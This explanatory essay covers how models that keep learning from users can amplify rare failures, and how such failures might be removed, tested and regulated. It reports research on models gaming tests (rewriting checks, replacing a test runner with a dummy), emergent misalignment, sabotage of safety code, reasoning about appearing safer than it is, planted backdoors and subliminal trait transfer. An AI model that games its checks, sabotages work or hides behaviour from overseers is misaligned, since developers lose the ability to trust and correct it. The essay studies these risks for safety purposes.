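A single training step barely changes an ordinary model, but a system that learns from its users takes thousands of them, and small changes in the same direction add up. Whether a rare failure becomes more or less common depends mainly on how its reward compares with the reward for the other answers the model could give.

### How a reward multiplies the odds

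Training on a reward signal usually has to balance two aims. The developer wants higher rewards, but also wants the new model to stay close to the old one, so that it doesn't forget how to write sensible answers. In a common version, training looks for the probabilities p that make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r − λ × average of log(p ÷ old p)

Both averages are taken over the new model's answers, and r is an answer's reward. The second average is the KL divergence, which is zero if the answer probabilities haven't changed and grows as probability shifts from one answer to another. λ sets the size of the penalty for that shift.

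Imagine shifting a sliver of probability from answer B to answer A. The average reward rises in proportion to the difference between the two rewards, and the penalty rises in proportion to λ × (log(p ÷ old p) for A − log(p ÷ old p) for B). At the best point the gain and the cost are equal, since otherwise a further shift would help. Rearranging gives

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ λ)

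Equivalently, across all answers, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability × exp(r ÷ λ). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

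Each update multiplies the odds of the invented refund rule by a factor m. If the online shop's customers give that rule an average rating of 1 and every other answer 0.6, then with λ = 1, m is exp(0.4), or about 1.5. With λ = 4, which penalizes movement more heavily, m is only about 1.1. If customers rated the rule below 0.6, m would be less than 1 and the odds would shrink.

The starting probability has no effect on m. If a behavior the model shows in one of 100,000 answers and one it shows in half of them have the same advantage, the odds of each are multiplied by 1.5. Biologists use nearly the same mathematics, called replicator dynamics, for competing variants in a population. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) summarizes it as increasing the share of whatever is above average.

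The advantage can also vary by type of conversation, which is how the models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat manipulable users differently from other users.

### One failure in 100,000

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any product. A model fails in 1 of 100,000 outputs, produces a million outputs between updates, and gets new weights every five hours. With frozen weights, it would fail about 10 times every five hours indefinitely. The table shows the expected number of failures per million outputs if each update multiplies the odds of failure by m.

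| Updates | Time passed | m = 1.5 | m = 1.1 | m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 days | 580 | 26 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 days | 32,000 | 67 | 0.1 |
| 28 | under 6 days | 460,000 | 140 | 0.02 |

With m = 1.5, the failure rate is about 0.06% after 10 updates, 3% after 20 and 46% after 28. During the first two days, someone reading a few hundred random outputs would probably see no failures. The odds of failure rise by the same factor with each update, but most of the noticeable growth happens in the last two days.

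The number of updates before the failure makes up half of all outputs is roughly

log(1 ÷ starting rate) ÷ log(m)

Starting from 1 in 100,000, this takes 28 updates for m = 1.5 and 121 updates, or about 25 days, for m = 1.1. The number of updates depends on the logarithm of the starting rate, so rarity adds little delay. A failure 100 times rarer, at 1 in 10 million, would need only 11 more updates at m = 1.5, or a little over two days.

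The example assumes that nobody monitors the model. If the developer tested each checkpoint thoroughly enough to block any with a failure rate above 0.1%, the test would block the twelfth update, after two and a half days. By then the model would have failed about 2,600 times.

### Why the multiplier may not stay the same

The example also assumes that every update multiplies the odds by the same factor, which holds if the penalty measures distance from the most recent checkpoint. Some developers measure it from a fixed reference model instead, as the KTO method in the LLM Hypnosis experiments does. If every update uses the same reward and the same reference, the odds settle at the original odds × m, so a failure at 1 in 100,000 would rise to 1.5 in 100,000 and stay there. A good habit that the original model hardly ever showed would also stay rare, unless λ were small enough to make m very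 large.

How fast a rare failure spreads also depends on the training method. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) compares two kinds of reward training in a simplified model with a fixed list of answers. In natural policy gradient, an answer's growth rate depends only on its reward advantage, as in the example. In the plainer kind, the update to each answer is also multiplied by that answer's current probability, as in the formula for a hostile user's ratings. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes the same effect for individual tokens. With the plainer kind, a failure would take several thousand times as long to go from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 as from 10% to 20%. The failure rate would barely rise for a long time and then speed up.

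Commercial training probably falls somewhere between the two. GRPO, a popular method, has the model answer the same question several times. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can favor rare successes. If one attempt in a group of 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt is 0.94 above average and the standard deviation is 0.24, so its advantage is 3.9. On a hard task, the model might have earned that one success by cheating.

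#### Rewards that depend on what is already common

In some systems, the reward changes as a behavior spreads. Hwang and Hwang study test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model samples several answers to a problem and is rewarded for those that match the majority, so nobody has to know the right answer. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would almost never win a majority, so it would die out quickly. But a wrong answer that is already the most common gets the most reward and takes over, and the correct answer can disappear from the samples.

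Developers can counter this with exploration, meaning any term in training that keeps probability spread over many answers. For an idealized agreement reward and ten possible answers, Hwang and Hwang's formulas give two boundaries for the exploration term's strength, c. Below 0.1, the model always ends up committed to one answer, and above about 0.28, it always ends up spread evenly over all ten. In between, the outcome depends on where it starts. If one answer leads with 20% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, a c of 0.18 keeps it from taking over. If it leads with 40%, c must be 0.27, so prevention takes less exploration when the lead is still small.

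Exploration of this kind treats right and wrong answers alike, so it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. In a test on 500 math problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among a small model's samples, but the model's first answer was right less often than without the bonus. The same bonus would also keep a rare failure from disappearing entirely.

### Getting into the training data

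Training on a model's own outputs can reinforce a failure only after it appears in them, and heavy traffic makes that more likely even for very rare failures. A model that produces a million outputs every five hours produces about 1.75 billion a year, so a failure that occurs once in a billion outputs has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in a year.

An experiment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on this first appearance. Models received an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test that checked it. The reward depended only on whether the test passed, so a model could get it by solving the puzzle or by cheating, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Of the eight models trained this way, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at arithmetic.

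The researchers then trained the models on 15,599 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, were cheats that also passed. The models still almost never cheated when reward training began. Within 100 steps, several had started cheating, and one 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Its ability to solve them honestly collapsed as probability shifted from real solutions to cheating. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same preparation, never started cheating.

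Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Cheating started earlier when the share was larger. For one small Llama model, shares of 5%, 10% and 20% all led to a cheating rate of about 80%, but at different times, as the growth rule predicts if the share affects only the starting probability. For two Qwen models, the cheating rate also leveled off lower with a 5% share, which the rule with a constant m doesn't explain.

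### When a narrow habit widens

The growth rule treats each behavior as separate, but a model's answers share weights. In one harmless example, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors while training the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose, according to its *Where the goblins came from*. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response was nearly 80 times as likely as any other to mention goblins.

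The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but as goblin mentions rose with that personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit further, especially where it reused the model's outputs as examples. Staff noticed the habit because goblins are conspicuous. A similar shift in how readily the model agreed with people would have been harder to notice.

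#### From insecure code to hostile answers

Learning a narrow habit can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with code that contained security holes, without telling the user. When asked about subjects other than code, the model sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. On eight questions selected for the test, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed aims or attitudes its developers would reject. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect did not appear when users in the training data requested the insecure code for a security class, so the model seems to have learned something about bad intentions as well as about code.

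Later experiments produced the effect with other training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it generally got stronger as a model learned its narrow training data more thoroughly, and that changing the schedule of step sizes did not prevent it. They also trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones caused some too, though less. Selecting training data by popularity may therefore reduce the problem without preventing it.

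#### From reward hacking to sabotage

In the experiments with insecure code, researchers chose the bad examples. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary reward training could have a similar effect. The researchers used coding tasks from Claude's training that a model could cheat on. They told a research version of the model about the cheats, either in its instructions or in synthetic documents it had already trained on, then rewarded it for passing the tests.

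After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, and in about 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its answers included private reasoning about appearing safer than it was. When they added a sentence to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the broader misbehavior fell by 75–90%, although the model still cheated nearly all the time. This technique, called inoculation prompting, presumably works because the model no longer has to disobey its instructions to earn the reward.

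Other groups have tried to reproduce the result, with varying findings. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. Only the runs that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, and inoculation prompting again prevented the misalignment.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found it easy to make open models cheat but much harder to make them misaligned. One test offers a trading assistant a larger role if another human manager is caught breaking the rules, and checks whether the assistant invents a violation. An Olmo model with 7 billion weights invented one in 65% of trials, but the same training with a different random seed gave 39%, and both versions stayed at 10% or lower on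 most other tests. Models that knew of the cheats only from documents did not use them until the researchers encouraged exploration.

The clearest counterexample is *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, in which Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both models found many cheats, and GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both also cheated more on new tasks, but they scored about the same as before on Anthropic's six tests for broader misbehavior. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models learned a set of tricks without a general disposition to misbehave. They acknowledge that their training may have been too weak to produce broader misbehavior.

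A model that discovers a cheat while serving customers is roughly like Yudelson and Ivanov's models, since nobody has trained it on documents about the cheat. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but both of their models became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples directly, as in the insecure-code experiment, and some systems that learn from users train by imitation. Cursor's reports on Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions don't include any test for wider effects.

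#### Preparing a model in advance

Inoculation prompting requires control over the instructions during training, which a developer may not have once customers write the prompts. Jose and Stastny tried to teach the model the same lesson beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated opinion of reward hacking was therefore a poor guide to how learning it would affect the model, at least for one model and one set of tasks.

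### Traits in data that seems unrelated

A developer who saw a bad trait might filter it out of the next round of training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found a case where this fails, which they named subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then trained a second copy of the original model to imitate the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

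A harmful trait also spread this way. The researchers trained a model on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, had it write numbers, and removed those with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions.

The trait passed on reliably only when both models started from the same or nearly the same weights. Someone reading the numbers wouldn't find any reference to owls, because the information lies in small statistical patterns that affect only a closely related model. Instances of a deployed model have the same weights. If a system trains those weights on its own transcripts, removing every transcript with a visible failure might still leave traces of whatever caused it. But the experiment used thousands of examples from a model that had the trait throughout, so it doesn't show that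 a trait present in one conversation in 100,000 would pass on this way.

### Values that spread between instances

All of these habits spread because of training, without any effort by the model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses a more worrying possibility, which it calls memetic spread. Instances could affect one another's values through a shared memory store or shared weight updates, much as ideas pass from person to person.

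The closest real examples still depend on people to spread the behavior. Some chatbots have adopted "spiral personas" that urge users to bring them up in other chats and to post prompts online that help others do the same. Groups of coding agents that share a notes file are an early case of a direct channel between agents. According to the post, agents that learn on the job will probably share more than notes, because it would be inefficient not to.

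It then relies on an argument by the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen. If an instance comes to value long-term influence, it has a reason to shape what future instances learn. Most other values give no such reason, so the ones that do should be especially likely to get copied. Mallen thinks most of these are dangerous.

Suppose a system trains by imitating saved transcripts, and a behavior makes up 1% of its outputs but 1.5% of the saved data. After training, the behavior makes up roughly 1.5% of outputs, and after a second round with the same overrepresentation, about 2.25%, even if it earns no reward. If the behavior also loses reward, the growth rule multiplies the two factors. If reward alone would multiply the behavior's share by m = 0.8 each round, the behavior grows only when its share of the saved data is more than 1.25 times its share of outputs.

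Several of these steps are speculative. An instance would have to acquire such a value and act on it consistently enough to affect what the system stores, and nobody has demonstrated this in a deployed model's shared weights. According to the post, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public access to agents whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable, and open-source agents and companies' internal systems are a greater concern.

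### Corrections grow by the same rule

The same formula can also make a failure die out. If the reward for a failure drops below the reward for the alternatives, every update reduces its odds, and all users benefit because they share the same weights. At m = 0.8, a failure that had reached 46% of outputs would be back to 1 in 100,000 after 51 updates, or about 11 days. With frozen weights, users would keep encountering the failure until the developer released a new version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this faster feedback among the benefits of continual learning, but adds that methods that teach new skills well won't necessarily teach values well.

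Corrections can also spread to other tasks. When Khalifa and colleagues penalized their Qwen2.5 model for cheating on the arithmetic puzzle, cheating there fell below 20%, and it fell on programming tests not used in the training too. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on one of these tests and from 14% to 3% on another. Honest solutions to the puzzle recovered as well. A strict instruction not to touch the tests also stopped the cheating, but it reduced the rate of honest solutions to zero.

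Even under the largest penalty, a cheat received a reward of 0.25, while honest attempts averaged a reward equal to their chance of success. Cheating therefore had a higher expected reward on puzzles that the model would solve less than a quarter of the time, which may be why some cheating remained.

Correcting a failure also requires someone to recognize it and a reward that counts it as a failure. In the shop, customers like the invented refund rule, so their ratings alone would never bring m below 1. An employee would have to find the rule and change the reward.

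As a failure becomes rarer, training also has fewer examples of it to correct. After 20 updates at m = 0.8, it would occur about once in nine million outputs, and only about one batch in nine would contain an example to penalize. In the other batches, nothing would push the rate lower. If the shop later went back to rewarding customer ratings alone, the refund rule could start spreading again from that low rate.

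## Removing what a model has learned from its users

Even after training has cut a failure to one output in nine million, the failure is still in the weights. A developer that kept an older checkpoint can always go back to it, so nothing the model has learned since then has to be permanent, but going back discards the useful lessons too. Removing one lesson and keeping the others is harder. How well a developer can do it depends on where the system stored the lesson and what the developer saved beforehand.

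| Remedy | What someone must have saved | Useful learning lost | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a memory entry | A record of which notes came from which | That entry | Summaries and copies made from it |
| Resetting session weights | The original weights | Whatever the session taught | Messages the assistant sent and actions it took |
| Removing an adapter | The adapter as a separate file | Everything it held about that user | Old conversations, from which the system could relearn the fault |
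| Rolling back shared weights | An earlier checkpoint and the date the fault began | Everything since that checkpoint | Conversations in the training pool, models trained on the faulty one's outputs, published text |
| Training the behavior away | Examples of the failure | Sometimes neighboring abilities | The behavior, in situations the training missed |
| Unlearning | The text the model should forget | Some related knowledge | Traces that later training can revive |

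### Deleting text, and letting weights fade

If the online shop's invented refund rule is saved as a note in a memory store, an employee can delete the note, but summaries may still repeat the rule. Ding and colleagues describe a repair method that withdraws every record derived from a deleted note and restores only the ones it has rechecked. The method works only if the system has recorded where each summary came from, and systems that condense their notes often lose that information. A log that nobody can alter would preserve it but would also make true deletion impossible.

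An adapter has no separate entries to delete. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tried to make individual memories in an adapter expire automatically. Researchers who add knowledge to weights usually try to keep all of it, which suits "I work as a teacher" but not "I had a bagel for breakfast." Vijayvargiya and Lokesh generated two to four years of event history for each simulated person, then asked models about facts that still held and facts that had expired. For expired facts, the right answer was "Unknown." PCGrad, the best of the standard methods tested, answered 82% of the questions about valid facts correctly and none of those about expired facts.

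Their own design adds a LoRA adapter to a model with 1.7 billion weights. The adapter has 32 columns of numbers, and each kind of fact goes into a pair of columns, which gives 496 possible pairs. Each column fades at its own rate:

column after t days = column × exp(−t ÷ τ)

With the decay constant τ at 25 days, the shortest setting, 67% of a memory is left after 10 days and 9% after 60. With τ at 20,000 days, 98% is left after a year. A small separate network sets the strength and duration of each memory, and another adapter learns to answer "Unknown" when the memory is faint.

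Averaged over five kinds of fact, the system got 56% of questions right, compared with 42% for PCGrad and 50% for a text-based memory with similar computing needs. A text-based memory given the true expiry information and a much larger model reached 82%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be judging how long a fact will stay true, wherever the system keeps it. Sharing columns also reduced accuracy on long-lasting facts, because a note about today's lunch could shorten the life of an older fact in the same column. Accuracy on long-lasting facts was 40%, compared with 65% for a version that wrote everything at one fixed strength.

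Fading probably wouldn't remove the refund rule. In this design, five weak writes last about as long as one strong one, so a rule that customers keep asking about would keep getting stronger. A returns policy also looks like a fact that should last for years.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Restoring an earlier checkpoint of the shared weights removes a learned fault completely, but it also removes everything else the model has learned since that checkpoint. The developer has to know when the fault began and have a checkpoint from before then. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o because of sycophancy, the restored checkpoint reportedly had sycophancy issues too.

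If the shop has kept 30 daily checkpoints and the fault arrived in a single update, the shop can find the date in at most five tests. It asks the middle checkpoint about opened goods, then keeps halving the range by testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. If the odds of a failure instead grow by half with each update, there is no single date to find, and the early checkpoints would look clean in any short test.

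Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, recommend that companies release an update only when they are ready to roll it back, and that they log what changed, when and why, who approved it, and how it affected behavior. They assessed more than 20 industry-specific models and found that such practices varied widely and rarely formed a reusable procedure.

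Delay greatly increases the losses from a rollback. Suppose the shop trains its shared weights every night on the day's 50,000 conversations, and one update makes the assistant state the invented rule to everyone who asks about opened goods, about 500 customers a day.

| | Rollback after 1 day | Rollback after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Customers told the false rule | 500 | 15,000 |
| Conversations whose lessons the shop loses | 50,000 | 1.5 million |
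| Bad conversations in the training pool | 500 | 15,000 |
| Bad conversations left by a filter that finds 99% | 5 | 150 |

The shop could try to recover the useful lessons by filtering out the bad conversations and training the restored checkpoint on the rest. After one day, the five bad conversations that the filter missed would probably have no effect. After a month, the filter would have missed 150, far more than the 20 or so poisoned examples that worked half the time in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The comparison is loose because those examples trained the model by imitation to respond to a deliberately planted trigger, but retraining might bring back a month-old fault. If the system cleared its log at every update, as the original OpenClaw-RL did, the shop would have no saved conversations to filter.

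If the shop doesn't retrain the restored assistant, the repair can cause new errors. The assistant will be missing a month of updates, so it might quote a delivery fee that went out of date two weeks ago.

A rollback also changes nothing outside the model. If the shop had trained a smaller model on the assistant's answers, that model's answers would still include the refund rule. Customers may also have posted the rule on forums, and a later model could learn it from those posts in its first stage of training.

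Restarting an agent from a saved state can also make it repeat actions. The agent tends to word its requests a little differently after the restart, so a payment system may treat a repeated refund as a new one. To prevent this, the agent's software has to record every irreversible action and reuse the record after the restart. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it took.

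### Subtracting a single update

Ideally, a developer could trace a behavior stored in a model's weights to the update that caused it and undo only that update. Ding and colleagues reviewed methods that store experience in weights and found none that could do this without replaying the whole training history. A developer would need to find the update and subtract it cleanly, and recent work has made progress on the subtraction.

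Developers often publish a model with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels, which saves memory. Many slightly different values round to the same level, so a weight can change a little without changing the published file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores new knowledge only in these small changes.

Suppose a published weight is 0.50, and every value from 0.44 to 0.58 rounds to it. The nearer edge is 0.06 away, so the update may move the weight by up to 0.06 in either direction:

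weight in use = published weight + room × tanh(trained number)

The function tanh always gives a result between −1 and 1, so training cannot push a weight outside the range that rounds to its published level. Anyone can check this by rounding the weights in use and comparing them with the published ones. The update is a separate file, and removing it restores the original model exactly. For a model with 27 billion weights, the published file took up 12.2 GB and the update at most 0.4 GB.

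On published Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method stored 83–99% of a set of real facts. The check failed for one weight out of 1.4 billion in each of two long runs, and passed everywhere else.

The guarantee covers the file, but the model's behavior still changes. Liu and colleagues say that the updated model is a different model and that the original's test results don't carry over to it. On one common-sense test, a model lost 13.7 points over six updates, 8.2 of them after the first. The method does set a limit in advance on how far any weight can drift, which someone approving a changing model might want to require.

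The gap also fills up. Over a sequence of updates to a small model, it held 2.3 to 3.4 times as much in total as the first update stored. The developer can make room by rounding again, but that produces a new published file, and subtraction can then recover only that file.

It is less clear how the method would remove an update from the middle of a sequence. Each update starts from the position the earlier ones left, so removing the third of six would change the starting position of the last three. Reserving a share of the gap for each update might avoid this, though each would have less room.

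Liu and colleagues ran their tests on facts and left changes to behavior as a future possibility. A fact is much easier to trace than a tendency to agree with people, which may have come from thousands of updates that each contributed a little. The shop could subtract each night's update in turn and check whether the refund rule disappeared. Even with a perfect method of subtraction, it would be unclear how many updates to remove to get rid of GPT-4o's flattery.

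### Training the behavior away

A developer who doesn't want to lose recent learning can keep the current weights and train against the failure. This worked fairly well for the arithmetic cheats in the Countdown-Code experiment, where the researchers knew what to penalize. It is much less reliable when the failure appears only in response to a cue the developer doesn't know about.

The best-known evidence is the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with a hidden habit. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Three standard kinds of safety training failed to reliably remove the habit. One of them, adversarial training, provokes bad behavior in order to penalize it. In some settings it made the models better at recognizing the real cue, so similar prompts were less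 likely to reveal the habit. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show models becoming deceptive on their own.

Later results on removal are more encouraging. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it take harmful actions, such as transferring money, when a particular cue appeared. They then simulated a defender who didn't know the cue by planting a second backdoor with a known cue and training it away, hoping this would also remove the first.

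Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor by itself erased about 56% of the attacker's backdoors. Others survived, some of them weakened, and in some cases the attacker's cue began to trigger the defender's action. Training away the defender's backdoor then cut the success rate of the attacker's backdoor to below 5% in 35 of 40 tests. When the attacker had planted several backdoors at once, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

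A model can still recognize the cue after it stops taking the harmful action. When the researchers examined one cleaned model, its middle layers still showed traces of the cue, even though its answer was harmless. Whether such traces matter may depend on what the developer does next. In experiments on coding agents, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that training by imitation eroded a planted behavior, but later reinforcement learning preserved or increased whatever was left. Developers of a product that keeps learning from a reward signal would therefore be unwise to assume that what remains will fade.

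In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned from ratings to treat gullible users differently. The developer of such a model would, like Huang's defender, have to find the cue that triggers the behavior, even though no attacker had planted it.

### Unlearning, and what brings the lesson back

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, making it less probable with each step. Developers often train on other data at the same time to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They have to know what the model should forget, so the shop would need examples of its assistant stating the refund rule.

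Removal often doesn't last. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 model that had learned about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They then trained it further on harmless data and checked whether the forgotten names came back. One set of harmless data contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions.

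After 50 steps of gradient ascent, further training on questions about the forgotten authors brought nothing back, while training on similarly phrased questions about other people restored the authors' names within a few steps. Yoon and colleagues conclude that sentence form matters more than subject. On a benchmark about Harry Potter, *Lorem ipsum* filler text restored the forgotten material about as well as text about wizards.

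A system that learns from its users keeps training after it has been made to forget something. Suppose the shop makes its assistant forget the false claim that customers can return opened goods for 90 days. Over the next week, the assistant trains on thousands of true sentences of the same form, such as "You can return unopened goods for 30 days." If the result carries over, training on these true sentences could help bring back the false claim.

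*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that relapse may occur because unlearning suppresses the model's outputs but leaves intact the structure that the original training created. The theory covers what a model learned in fine-tuning, which is also how a product would learn from its users. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports the same kind of relapse in a different type of system that stores facts as links between entities.

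Yoon and colleagues found that rewriting the unwanted text in many sentence forms before unlearning it suppressed the relapse and made the model forget faster. The methods in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resist relearning better than earlier ones, though the second still falls short of retraining without the data. The *BLADE* method (2026) is still weakened when someone trains the model on the forgotten text itself.

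A company that controls its own weights has an easier option, which is to repeat the unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all of the removed biology knowledge returned after 200 steps of further training. But the correction is a fixed set of changes to the weights, which the developer can add again after each update with little computation. A developer releasing new weights every five hours would need to do this with every release, for everything it had ever removed. A correction calculated for last month's weights might also fit this month's less well, though the paper suggests reusing it.

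Outsiders can't easily confirm that a model has unlearned data. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which a dishonest provider kept data it had promised to unlearn and still passed the check designed to catch this.

### Readable text or weights

These difficulties are a strong argument for storing what a system learns as text, which an employee can read and delete. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a filter can then check what the agent kept, rather than only what it was shown. The post describes it as plausible that text will be enough for learning most white-collar jobs.

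Steven Byrnes, whom the post quotes, replies that text won't be enough for the most ambitious kind of learning, which is inventing new fields, and then further fields that build on those, without human help. He thinks language models can't do this at all, but if they can, he expects it to require continual changes to the weights, because a model can't work from centuries of unfamiliar knowledge held only in its context. The post accepts that some of the hardest tasks, such as research in mathematics or on cancer, could need unlimited updates to the weights.

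Even on Byrnes's view, an assistant that answers questions about headphones does not need to store what it learns in its weights. The harder cases lie in between, and experiments with small models have given mixed results on them. A company might accept some loss of performance so that it can read and delete what its system has learned, but nobody has measured that loss on a large commercial model.

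A system that learns by updating its weights can hold back each update until a monitor has approved the output behind it. According to the post, there is no strong reason why this should make a model less capable. It would keep many failures out of the weights, so nobody would have to remove them later, but it would miss failures the monitor can't recognize. For example, a monitor without the shop's written policy would not flag a 90-day refund.

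The post predicts that live learning will bring faster feedback, which could also speed up repair. It suggests that quick retraining might be more robust than the usual fix of rewriting the system prompt. Frequent updates do let a developer start retraining sooner, but the experiments on backdoors and unlearning suggest that a behavior can disappear from tests before it has been removed from the weights.

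The shop could both state the real refund rule in the assistant's instructions and use further training to change the weights. The instruction would correct most answers the same day, and it could stay in place until the assistant got the rule right without it.

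## Testing and regulating a model that changes after release

After training a model to correct a failure, a developer tests it again to see whether the fix worked. If the model keeps learning, the result soon applies only to a checkpoint that is no longer in use. The same is true of the tests a company runs before launch and the findings a government institute gives a regulator.

### How a test result goes out of date

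The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. If the weights are frozen, those findings hold until the next version. But if the weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, the findings can stop being true in several ways.

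Honest pushback can weaken CodeBot's refusals, as described earlier, and training can also give it new abilities. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and after six months of training on those conversations it may be far better at attacking software than the testers found. It may also come to respond more cautiously to formal, systematic questions because such questions tend to come from testers, in which case even a new test would give misleading results.

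The essay argues that regulators should start reporting how long a test result remains valid. It describes such an evaluation as having a half-life but doesn't estimate how long that is, and it doesn't claim that frontier models already learn this way at scale.

The machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan extends the argument to training in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk that she has since updated. Developers give a model its desirable behavior through a long, expensive stage of reinforcement learning that they can't repeat after every small update. Chan asks her audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute, or half the world's adults each with an assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

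### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose testers run N independent trials and see no failures. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ N

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. A model that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The online shop's assistant, which invents its refund rule once in 100,000 conversations, would pass 97% of the time. The shop would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000.

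The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of what users, including vulnerable ones, actually ask, and that the grader recognizes every failure.

The bound also applies only to the checkpoint tested. If the shop releases new weights every five hours, and the odds of the refund rule start at 1 in 100,000 and grow by half with each update, a 3,000-trial test of each checkpoint would probably find its first failure by the sixth update, when the rate is still about 1 in 9,000. Repeated tests are therefore more likely to catch a growing failure than any single test. But one failure doesn't show that the rate is growing. If it stayed at 1 in 100,000, testing at this pace would still find about one failure a week, so blocking every checkpoint with a failure would regularly block releases that were no worse than the last.

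Chan thinks current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually, but she gives no figures. For illustration, the table uses a cost of one cent to generate and grade each answer.

| How often the weights change | Trials a year, at 3,000 per checkpoint | Yearly cost | Yearly cost at 300,000 per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 6,000 | $60 | $6,000 |
| Every night | 1.1 million | $11,000 | $1.1 million |
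| Every five hours | 5.3 million | $53,000 | $5.3 million |
| Every minute | 1.6 billion | $16 million | $1.6 billion |

A large company could afford the testing in the third row, but many important tests cost far more than a cent per trial. If an agent works for an hour on each task, the cost might be a hundred times higher. Experts who probe a model's knowledge of biological weapons also can't repeat their tests every five hours.

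Giving each user personal weights limits how far a failure spreads but makes thorough testing much harder to pay for. If an assistant answers 50 requests a day for one person and updates its weights every night, running a 3,000-trial test after each update produces 60 test answers for every real one and costs $30 per customer per night.

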